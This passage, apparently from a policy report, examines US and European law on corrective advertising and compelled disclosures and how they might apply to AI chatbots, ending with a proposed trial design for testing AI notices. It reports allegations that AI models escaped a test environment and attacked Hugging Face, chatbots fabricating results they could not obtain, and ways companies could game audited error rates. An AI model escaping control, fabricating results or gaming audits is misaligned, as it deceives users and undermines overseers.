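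In the Doan's case, the evidence that advertising had caused the belief came mostly from Mazis, who compared surveys from before and after the campaign. Belief in Doan's effectiveness had risen by 0.5 to 1.25 points on a seven-point scale relative to Advil, Bayer and Tylenol. Belief in its safety, which the campaign had not made claims about, had fallen roughly as much as it had for the other products. This makes it less likely that people had just come to see the brand more favorably overall. But Mazis also found that beliefs about Doan's itself had risen only slightly, and that much of the relative gain came from a decline in beliefs about the other brands.

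Henderson called the evidence "thin and somewhat fragmentary" but upheld the order. The FTC's evidence that the belief would linger was the survey taken six months after the campaign, along with the campaign's length, its consistency and the importance of pain relief to buyers. An administrative judge had earlier refused to order a correction, calling the remedy too "drastic". The test is therefore strict as written, but a regulator can meet it with two decent surveys.

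### Beliefs that no advertiser created

Most of the misbeliefs about AI in this report would be hard to fit into that test. Nobody has shown that an AI company's advertisements persuaded the 45% of Americans who think chatbots look up answers in a database. They may have got the idea from search engines, films or the news, or guessed. The public's forecasts of slow AI progress fit even less well, since AI companies have mostly advertised fast progress.

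The test also covers advertising that reinforces a belief, so the company doesn't have to be the belief's only source. If films taught people that machines have feelings and a company then sold its chatbot as a friend who cares, the company could still be responsible. A regulator could use evidence like the experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which a short companion video raised people's ratings of AI's emotional capacities. The regulator would still need to show that the company's own advertisements had a similar effect on its customers.

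Beliefs are harder to address when they come from the tone or length of a product's answers. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, for example, longer explanations gave people unearned confidence. American law prohibits deceptive practices generally, not just deceptive advertisements, so a regulator could argue that an unjustifiably confident tone is deceptive, though courts have little experience with this argument. The company could reply that the tone came from training and that nobody meant it as a claim about accuracy, but the FTC doesn't usually have to prove intent.

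It may also be harder to show that a false belief about AI will persist and remain false, because a newer model could make it true. Listerine's formula never changed, so the claim about colds could not become true. If a company advertises 95% accuracy for a model that achieves 85%, its next model might reach 95% before the case gets to court. People would then hold an accurate belief for a bad reason, and a correction might mislead them.

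In some older orders that Wright describes, the FTC argued more simply that an advertisement misleads people if it leaves out an unfavourable fact. It made sellers of baldness treatments disclose that the treatments did nothing in the vast majority of cases. It made the makers of Geritol, an iron supplement, say that most tired people don't lack iron. Much the same argument applies to a company that tests an AI tool on only one kind of writing but sells it for all kinds. The regulator doesn't need to prove that a false belief will linger, because the disclosure stops the current advertisement from misleading people.

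In another precedent, Royal Baking Powder had advertised its cream of tartar for 60 years before switching to cheaper phosphate. It removed the cream of tartar claim from its labels but kept their familiar design, and an appeals court agreed that it had to tell customers about the change. AI companies often replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, so a company that built its reputation on one model's test results might have to disclose that it had switched to a weaker one.

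### When the government can compel a notice

A law that applies to a whole industry doesn't depend on any company's past advertising. The main precedent for such laws is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court allowed Ohio to require such ads to mention those costs.

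Under *Zauderer*, a government can make a company disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its own goods or services. The requirement must be reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. The Supreme Court set this fairly lenient test because a company has little constitutional interest in withholding facts about what it sells. Several appeals courts have since applied the rule to disclosures that serve aims other than preventing deception, including country-of-origin labels on meat.

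If a notice falls outside *Zauderer*, it usually has to pass the stricter test from *Central Hudson* (1980). As Henderson quotes that test, the rule must directly advance a substantial interest, and it fails if it gives only "ineffective or remote support". It also fails if a more limited rule would work as well. A court could therefore strike down a required disclaimer because of evidence that disclaimers don't change beliefs, although that evidence matters much less under *Zauderer*.

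The Supreme Court narrowed *Zauderer* in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice saying that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Although the notice was true, the court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice described the state's services instead of the centres' own and because abortion is a controversial subject.

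California also required unlicensed centres to say that they were not licensed medical facilities. The court rejected this requirement too, even though the notice stated a plain fact about the centres. The state had not shown that people were confused, and the rule could have forced a centre to surround a two-word billboard with a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages. The court added that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, but it did not explain how long a warning must have been accepted to qualify.

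### Cigarettes, weedkiller and social media

Lower courts have disagreed about what counts as factual and uncontroversial.

| Required message | Ruling | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| First set of cigarette pictures | A federal appeals court in Washington blocked it in 2012 | The FDA abandoned the set |
| Second set of cigarette pictures | The Fifth Circuit found it constitutional in March 2024 | The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, but a Texas judge put the rule on hold in January 2025 for other reasons |
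| Cancer warning for glyphosate | The Ninth Circuit rejected it in November 2023 | A permanent ban on enforcing the warning remained in place |
| Texas health warnings on pornography websites | The Fifth Circuit rejected them in March 2024 | The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling in the case dealt only with age checks |
| Colorado notices to young social-media users | A federal judge blocked them in November 2025 | The ruling was preliminary |

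In 2012 the court in Washington thought that the cigarette pictures were meant more to provoke emotion than to inform. It also found no good evidence that they would reduce smoking, partly because the FDA had estimated that they would lower the smoking rate by only 0.088 percentage points. The trial by Brewer and colleagues, which used pictures from this set and found that more smokers tried to quit, came out four years after the ruling.

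The FDA changed its aim for the second set of cigarette warning pictures, using them to teach people about less familiar harms. The Fifth Circuit accepted that a picture can be factual even if it is upsetting. A judge later put the rule on hold for a different reason: Congress had written nine warnings and the FDA had issued eleven, so the agency had probably exceeded its authority. A rule can therefore survive a free speech challenge and still be blocked because the regulator rewrote a warning to make it clearer.

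The case on glyphosate, a weedkiller, is probably the most important for AI. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic", which triggered a California warning. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and most other regulators disagreed with the classification. California then proposed a longer warning that included both conclusions. The Ninth Circuit rejected even that version because its overall message was still that glyphosate is dangerous, which scientists disputed. One of the three judges dissented.

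The same court had been more permissive in 2019, when it allowed Berkeley to make phone shops tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines permit. The court considered the notice literally true, partly because it summarised existing government rules. But that year it also blocked San Francisco's warning on advertisements for sugary drinks, because the warning had to fill 20% of each advertisement and the city had not shown that a smaller one would not work.

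The Fifth Circuit decided its cigarette and pornography cases two weeks apart. It treated the link between smoking and disease as settled, but not Texas's claims about pornography's effects on the brain. The Colorado case raised a similar problem, because researchers still disagree about how much social media harms young people. Minnesota, California and New York have also passed social-media warning laws, so higher courts will probably have to resolve the question.

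### Three notices for an AI product

The table applies these rules to three possible notices. The figure of 12% is invented.

| Notice | Factual and undisputed? | About the company's own product? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This model wrongly answered 12% of drug-interaction questions in our tests" | Yes, if it identifies the test | Yes | Probably lawful |
| "This chatbot is not human" | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly lawful at the start of a chat, less certain if repeated often |
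| "Experts warn that this technology could cause human extinction" | The warnings exist, but the risk is disputed | Only partly | Probably unlawful |

A company's best argument against the error rate would be that the figure is misleading. Reuel and colleagues found that different organisations often report different scores for the same model. A company could also object that its customers rarely ask about drugs. The notice is safest if it names the test and model version and appears only where people ask about drugs. A single official "reliability score" for everything a chatbot does would be much easier to challenge.

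Nobody disputes that a chatbot isn't human, so a notice saying so is most open to challenge on whether anyone needs it. A company could argue that the notice solves a hypothetical problem, as the unlicensed centres did in *NIFLA*, and cite the persuasion experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, in which nearly all participants already knew they were talking to a chatbot. This argument is weaker for young children and for customer service, where people are often unsure whether they are talking to a human. It is also weaker against a single sentence on a screen than against an interruption every few minutes.

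The extinction notice closely resembles the glyphosate warning. It accurately reports that some experts are worried, but many readers would conclude that the product is dangerous. Adding that other experts disagree might not save the notice, since including the EPA's contrary view didn't save California's glyphosate warning. The notice is also about AI as a whole, so it would seem out of place on a narrow product such as a chatbot that books hair appointments.

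Under the stricter *Central Hudson* test, preventing extinction is a substantial interest, but the government would have to show that the notice helps to prevent it. The AI Impacts polls would offer little support, because arguments barely changed respondents' estimates of the risk.

The First Amendment doesn't stop a government from running its own campaign to warn the public about extinction. A government can also require a company to publish the results of its own risk assessments, as SB 53 does. That requirement is easier to defend, although courts could still object if a law made companies give opinions on matters they would rather not discuss. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social-media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech.

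The federal government may challenge some of the states' disclosure rules too. In December 2025, President Trump ordered officials to identify state AI laws that might violate the First Amendment by compelling disclosures.

### Notices to customers of a "robot lawyer" and an AI detector

The FTC has already made AI companies tell customers about its findings, though on a much smaller scale than Listerine's campaign. DoNotPay advertised its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer" but, according to the FTC, never tested whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The final order, from early 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. The order also bars the company from claiming to match a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

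Workado sold a tool that it said could detect AI-written text with 98% accuracy. The FTC said that the tool had been trained mainly on academic writing, and that independent tests found it was only 53% accurate on general text. In August 2025 the FTC finalised an order that required Workado to email eligible customers about the case, stop making accuracy claims it couldn't support, and keep evidence for any future ones.

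Wright distinguished corrective advertising, aimed at future buyers, from public notification, which can be aimed at past buyers. The emails from DoNotPay and Workado are much closer to notification. They avoid the low reach of the tobacco statements because the companies have their subscribers' addresses. But they don't reach other people who may hold the same belief, such as a student whose teacher relied on Workado's detector or someone who read about DoNotPay's "robot lawyer" in the news.

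These emails should have been relatively good at correcting beliefs, since they concerned one product and one specific claim, but nobody seems to have checked whether they were. As with Listerine and Doan's, the orders didn't require the companies to measure what customers believed afterwards. Some subscribers also received the warning years after using the product, too late to change how they handled a legal dispute.

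The FTC's willingness to bring such cases could change. In December 2025 it cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, after the administration's AI Action Plan called for a review of orders that might burden innovation. That order concerned fake reviews rather than inflated claims about accuracy, so its cancellation doesn't show that the FTC has given up on cases about accuracy claims.

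### Tesla's names

A product's name can mislead people every time they hear it, and a disclaimer has to counter that impression. In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", because the cars needed constant supervision from a human driver. Tesla replied that it disclosed this on its website and in its manuals.

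An administrative judge sided with California's DMV. In December 2025 the DMV adopted a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state, but gave the company time to comply. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving". In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid the suspension. Tesla has gone to court to overturn the finding that it advertised falsely.

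The DMV's remedy was to remove the misleading word, as Taha recommends for "additive-free" cigarettes. That should help new buyers, but existing owners won't learn from it that their idea of the car may be wrong.

There is decent evidence that such names affect what drivers believe. In a survey published in 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) asked more than 2,000 drivers about the names of five driver-assistance systems, without naming the manufacturers. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any other name. All five systems needed an attentive driver, so the differences mostly reflect the names, although some people had presumably read about Tesla's Autopilot.

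Introductory information also matters. In a 2020 study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 90 people learned about the same system under one of two names. Some heard about "AutonoDrive" in an introduction that stressed its abilities, and the others heard about "DriveAssist" in an introduction that stressed its limits. The "AutonoDrive" group was more likely to overestimate the system. The study changed the name and the introduction together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

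Experience with a system can undo what people first learned about it. In a simulator experiment published in 2013, Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems gave 51 people a correct, incomplete or incorrect description of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Over several drives, the groups' understanding converged on how the system behaved. But people tended to forget limits they had read about but never encountered. This is worrying for AI notices because a user may ask a chatbot hundreds of easy questions before asking one where the warning matters.

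A car's features can also shape drivers' beliefs more than its name does. In a 2022 IIHS survey of about 600 regular users, 53% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise has a modest name but lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads. Different people buy these cars, so the survey can't prove that the hands-free feature caused the overconfidence, but it suggests that renaming a product won't correct beliefs that using it reinforces.

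### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

The largest test of these ideas for chatbots began on 14 October 2026, when the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, but each is in its own state's court. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The states also say OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as generally trustworthy and reliable.

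The alleged harms include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and help with violence and suicide. Iowa also alleges that OpenAI failed to give proper warnings (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI has pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and safeguards for teenagers, and says that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

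The states also allege that ChatGPT's manner is part of the deception, because OpenAI designed it to be agreeable and to imitate compassion so that users would trust it. If a court accepts this argument, a company could be liable for a false belief created by its chatbot's manner, even if no advertisement stated that belief.

So far, the states suing OpenAI have reportedly made demands about what it does much more than what it says. *'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists demands for changes to how ChatGPT works, civil penalties, damages and the deletion of data. The states also want to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it meets safety conditions, which Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) describes as showing that the models are aligned with human values. Neither report mentions a demand for corrective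 advertising, but a court could still require warnings as part of an order that OpenAI protect users better.

If the states asked for a correction, they would face much the same questions as the FTC did with Doan's, though state courts apply their own consumer laws and needn't follow the federal test. "Safe" is a vaguer claim than "prevents colds", so the states would have to show what parents took it to mean. They would also need to separate the effect of OpenAI's assurances from everything else parents had heard about AI. Surveys could do this as Mazis did, by comparing beliefs about ChatGPT with beliefs about rival chatbots, and belief in claims OpenAI made with belief in claims it didn't make.

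Other states have made similar arguments. Florida's complaint, filed in June 2026, opens with OpenAI's phrase "Built with safety in mind", followed by "Not so" (News From The States). Florida wants a court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe (EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Such an order would end the claim but wouldn't correct anyone who already believes it. Texas has also sued OpenAI under its consumer laws (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). Kentucky's case against Character.AI is closer to a dispute about disclosure. The state accuses the company of failing to disclose that its chatbots could assure children they were real (Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*).

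California sued OpenAI in November over statements about frontier AI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the models that escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested such models under strict control, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's claim of strict control is more specific than a claim that its models are "safe", and a court can check it against records. But far fewer people have likely heard OpenAI's assurances about sandboxes than its assurances about children, so it would be harder to show that the sandbox assurances created a widespread false belief.

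These cases may well end in settlements. In August 2026 Meta settled claims by nearly every state, agreeing to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. A settlement can include a notice that a court might have hesitated to impose, because the company agrees to it. But states can also settle without a notice if they care more about money and product changes.

### Europe

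European regulators have more freedom than American ones to prescribe what companies say. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices lets member states empower courts or regulators to order a corrective statement after a misleading advertisement. It doesn't require proof that the company meant to deceive or, as the American rule does, that a false belief lingers.

European law also protects commercial speech, but European courts have given governments more latitude to require health warnings than American courts have. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice upheld combined picture and text warnings covering 65% of the front and back of cigarette packs. The AI Act itself requires the "this is AI" notice, and it lets the European Commission restrict a general-purpose model or order changes to it. A mandatory extinction warning would therefore face fewer constitutional obstacles in Europe than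 in the United States, but the Act doesn't require one.

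## How should a required AI disclosure be written and tested?

A law can prescribe either the words of a notice or the result it must achieve, leaving the wording to the company. Most corrective orders and AI laws prescribe the words, or at least which fact the company must convey. Warner-Lambert, for example, would have complied with the Listerine order even if nobody had believed the correction.

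Prescribed wording is simple to check and makes companies easier to compare. But the company still controls everything around that wording. In a 2017 abstract in Public Citizen's *Lauren Willis Article on Ordering Firms to Eradicate Their Own Fraud*, law professor Lauren Willis argues that firms can now follow detailed instructions meticulously and keep deceiving their customers.

### Prescribing a result

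Two years earlier, Willis had proposed in *Performance-Based Consumer Law* that companies should have to show that their customers understand what they are buying. The model is pollution law, which can limit what comes out of a factory's chimney without specifying the filter. In one example, at least 80% of the people who pay a bank's overdraft fee would have to know about the fee and its size when they decide to spend the money. Auditors would survey a random sample of customers who had just paid it. A bank that fell short might have to return some of the fees, and one that did well could wait longer for its next test.

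A company could also meet the target by changing its product to match what customers believe, for example by having a chatbot fetch polling-place addresses from an official database.

The FTC tried something similar in 1973, when it settled a case against the makers of Hawaiian Punch, which they had advertised as mostly fruit juice. The companies had to keep educating the public until surveys met one of three targets. The easiest was for 67% of all fruit-drink consumers to know that the drink contained less than 20% juice. It took ten years to meet that target, and even then only about 70% of recent buyers knew, far below the 95% target for that group. Willis points out that the companies had little incentive to hurry. The case is therefore a weak test of the idea, because the targets came without a deadline or a penalty.

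An 80% target would be very ambitious for correcting the belief that chatbots look up their answers, since only 28% of Americans chose the correct description in the Searchlight survey. An AI company could also fairly object that it didn't teach people the wrong answers. A more reasonable rule would require a randomised trial to show that people who see the company's notice give clearly better answers than people who see no notice.

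Britain already requires financial firms to help customers understand their products, but mostly lets the firms decide how. *Consumer understanding* (2026), a review by the Financial Conduct Authority, describes a firm that tested its product communications on vulnerable customers and redrafted them until they met a target of 80% correct recall of the key points. As one might expect when firms assess themselves, others said they had tested their communications but had little evidence of it, and several treated sales figures or a lack of complaints as proof that customers understood.

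Willis would instead use accredited auditors, paid by the companies but assigned at random so that they have less reason to please them. The proposal would probably cost regulators more than ordinary disclosure rules, and companies would pass the cost of testing on to customers. Companies would also look for ways to pass the tests without teaching customers anything, much as some factories built taller chimneys when regulators measured pollution at ground level. For example, a company could train its customers to recognise the right answer to a survey question. To counter this, Willis suggests mixing true and false statements, so that people who agree with everything fail, and interviewing a few customers in depth.

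A compromise might work better for AI. The regulator could write a default notice and let any company replace it with one that did better in an independent trial. Small companies could then use the default and avoid the cost of testing.

### Three notices for one false belief

The table gives three draft notices for people who think a chatbot looks up exact answers in a database.

| Draft notice | What it could correct | What it would leave alone |
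|---|---|---|
| "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." | The belief that a chatbot is never wrong | The database belief, and any estimate of how often it is wrong |
| "This chatbot does not look up exact answers in a database; it writes each reply by predicting which words should come next, even after searching the web." | The database belief | Any estimate of how often it is wrong |
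| "In October 2026, independent testers found that this chatbot gave wrong or outdated answers to about 1 in 10 questions about how to vote. Check with your election office." | Too much or too little trust on voting questions | The database belief, and trust on other subjects |

Readers can accept the disclaimer and still hold the false belief, because databases contain mistakes too. The correction contradicts the belief and supplies another explanation. Including such an explanation made corrections more effective in the warehouse-fire experiment. But some readers may take "predicting" to mean wild guessing and become too suspicious of a fairly reliable product.

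The correction also isn't true of every chatbot. A bank's chatbot may fetch a customer's balance from a database, so a law that imposed this sentence on all chatbots would make some companies mislead people. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, make a similar point about programming tools. Whether it's a mistake to expect a chatbot to run code, for instance, depends on the product, the date and the user's subscription.

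The error rate in the third notice comes from a test of seven chatbots done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. NPR reported on the test, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises that report. On voting questions, ChatGPT was wrong or outdated one time in ten, Copilot one in four and Claude one in three. Across all seven, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

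Someone who reads the error rate may still think the chatbot looks up answers in a database, but one where a tenth of the entries about voting are wrong. They would misunderstand how the chatbot works but judge the risk accurately, which is probably more useful to a voter than understanding how it works but misjudging the risk. The notice can't show which answers are wrong, but it names a better source.

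The disclosure's wording follows some of the advice in the FTC's *Putting Disclosures to the Test* (2016), a staff summary of a workshop on how to evaluate disclosures. One speaker explained that most people understand "1 in 10,000" much more easily than 0.01%. Another speaker had given payday-loan customers envelopes that showed either the cost of the loan or its annual percentage rate. Only the envelopes with the cost reduced later borrowing.

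Before a large trial, researchers should check that people understand each draft. An American standard for safety symbols requires that at least 85% of participants understand a symbol and that no more than 5% critically misread it. If a disclosure gives a chatbot's error rate, a critical misreading might be that the chatbot is right nine times out of ten on every subject, including medicine.

### Designing the trial

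Researchers could randomly assign chatbot users to see one of the three notices or none. The notice should appear where a company would normally put it, and nobody should tell participants to read it. Everyone would then use the chatbot to answer 20 questions about voting in an invented state, so that no real voter learns a wrong deadline.

Two of the 20 answers should be wrong, so that the "1 in 10" notice is true. Many experiments make about half of the answers wrong because this gives more information about how people respond to errors, but here it would make the notice false and penalise the people who believed it. Participants could accept each answer, reject it or check it on a mock government website, and they would earn money for getting it right. Comparing how often they accepted right and wrong answers would measure discernment. Asking them how many of the 20 answers they thought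 were right would measure calibration.

The questions about how chatbots work should come afterwards, because asking them beforehand would give participants a hint. Random assignment makes asking beforehand unnecessary, since the group without a notice shows what people believe without one. The survey shouldn't rely only on the Searchlight question, because the correction nearly repeats its right answer. Participants could also judge statements such as "The chatbot gives everyone who asks the same question the same stored answer", which is false, and rate their confidence. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of flattering chatbots, separated strong beliefs from weak ones by having people rate their confidence before and after they used a chatbot.

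This design would also test Mishra's argument that the database belief makes people trust chatbots too much. If the correction changed the belief but people accepted just as many wrong answers, the belief would matter less than Mishra suggests.

Researchers shouldn't treat clicks, or people's own reports of reading the notice, as evidence that they understood it. In one study described in the FTC summary, 80% of participants said they had read at least half of the risk information in a drug advertisement, but eye tracking showed that most had not read it. The workshop's speakers also recommended choosing the measures before the trial starts, so researchers can't pick whichever result looks best.

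A second survey about six weeks later should repeat the questions and the task. Until then, half of each notice group would keep seeing their notice whenever they used the chatbot, and the other half would not see it again. Results from the first half would show whether people stop paying attention to the notice, and those from the second half how much they forget without it.

### How many people the trial needs

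Suppose 45% of people without a notice hold the database belief. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the share who hold the belief without the notice and p₂ is the share with it. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a fall from 45% to 40%, this gives

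7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.2400) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,530

people per group, or about 6,100 for all four groups. A fall from 45% to 43% needs about 9,700 per group.

The required sample grows so quickly because it is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. The average difference also shrinks when fewer people read the notice. If a notice lowers the belief by five points among people who read it, but only 40% do, the average fall is two points and the trial needs more than six times as many participants.

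With 100 people per group, about the size of the groups Spearing and colleagues used to test ChatGPT's notice, a study would have only about an 11% chance of detecting a real fall from 45% to 40%. The fall would have to be about 19 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the study did detect the five-point fall, it would overestimate it at more than twice its true size, because a measured fall would have to be at least 13 points to be statistically significant.

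Comparing three notices with no notice creates three chances of a false positive, and a standard correction for this raises the number of people needed in each group from 1,530 to about 2,040. If 30% of participants then skip the second survey, each group needs about 2,900 people at the start, before allowing for the split between those who keep seeing the notice and those who don't. That is expensive for a university, but a company with millions of users could run the trial on a tiny fraction of them, with an independent auditor assigning the groups and analysing the results.

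### Error rates that go out of date

Published error rates for chatbots' election answers vary widely. In 2024 VOA reported a test in which 51% of answers were inaccurate. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that nearly 36% of answers in May 2026 had at least one factual error, and the October test found 13.9%. The researchers tested different chatbots with different questions, so these figures don't measure progress. With results this far apart, a company would have a lot of room to choose a favourable number.

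ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) notes that voting rules can vary by county and change between elections, so even a single error rate for voting may be too broad. An error rate can also fail to count answers that are accurate but leave out a necessary step. States United's *AI and Elections* found that ChatGPT and Google AI gave voters incomplete and inconsistent answers even as AI platforms became more accurate.

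Companies also dispute which version of a product researchers should test. Anthropic objected to the October results because the researchers had relied partly on its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. According to Bot Mutiny, the nonprofit had compared this interface with the public website and found similar answers. Meta made much the same objection to the 2024 test. A disclosure law could avoid this argument by requiring auditors to test the product the public uses.

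Auditors should write new questions for each test and keep them secret, because a developer could otherwise train its model on them. They also need enough questions to measure the error rate precisely. If a chatbot gets 10 of 100 questions wrong, its true error rate could easily be from about 4% to 16%. If it gets 100 of 1,000 wrong, the range narrows to about 8% to 12%.

A company could also improve its score by having the chatbot refuse difficult questions. The FTC summary describes a similar problem with report cards on deaths after heart surgery, which led some doctors to choose healthier patients. The test behind the notice should therefore also report how many questions the chatbot declined to answer.

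Unlike cigarettes, an AI product can also contradict its own warning. A chatbot that falsely claims to have checked an official database could undo the notice's correction in one reply. O'Brien and colleagues found 450 programming conversations in which users seemed to assume that a chatbot had an ability it lacked, such as opening a web page. The chatbot explicitly refused in only a minority of them, and sometimes it made up a result. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, so current models may do better. Still, the notice should be fixed text outside the conversation, and auditors should check whether the chatbot contradicts it when asked about it.

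An error-rate notice should expire after six months or when the company changes the model, whichever comes first. The company would then have to display a default notice, such as "Nobody has independently tested this version on voting questions", until an auditor produced a new figure. Without that default, a company with an embarrassing error rate could stop displaying it by releasing a slightly different model. The disclaimer and the correction could last longer, but they also need retesting, because people may stop noticing them and a new product may work differently.
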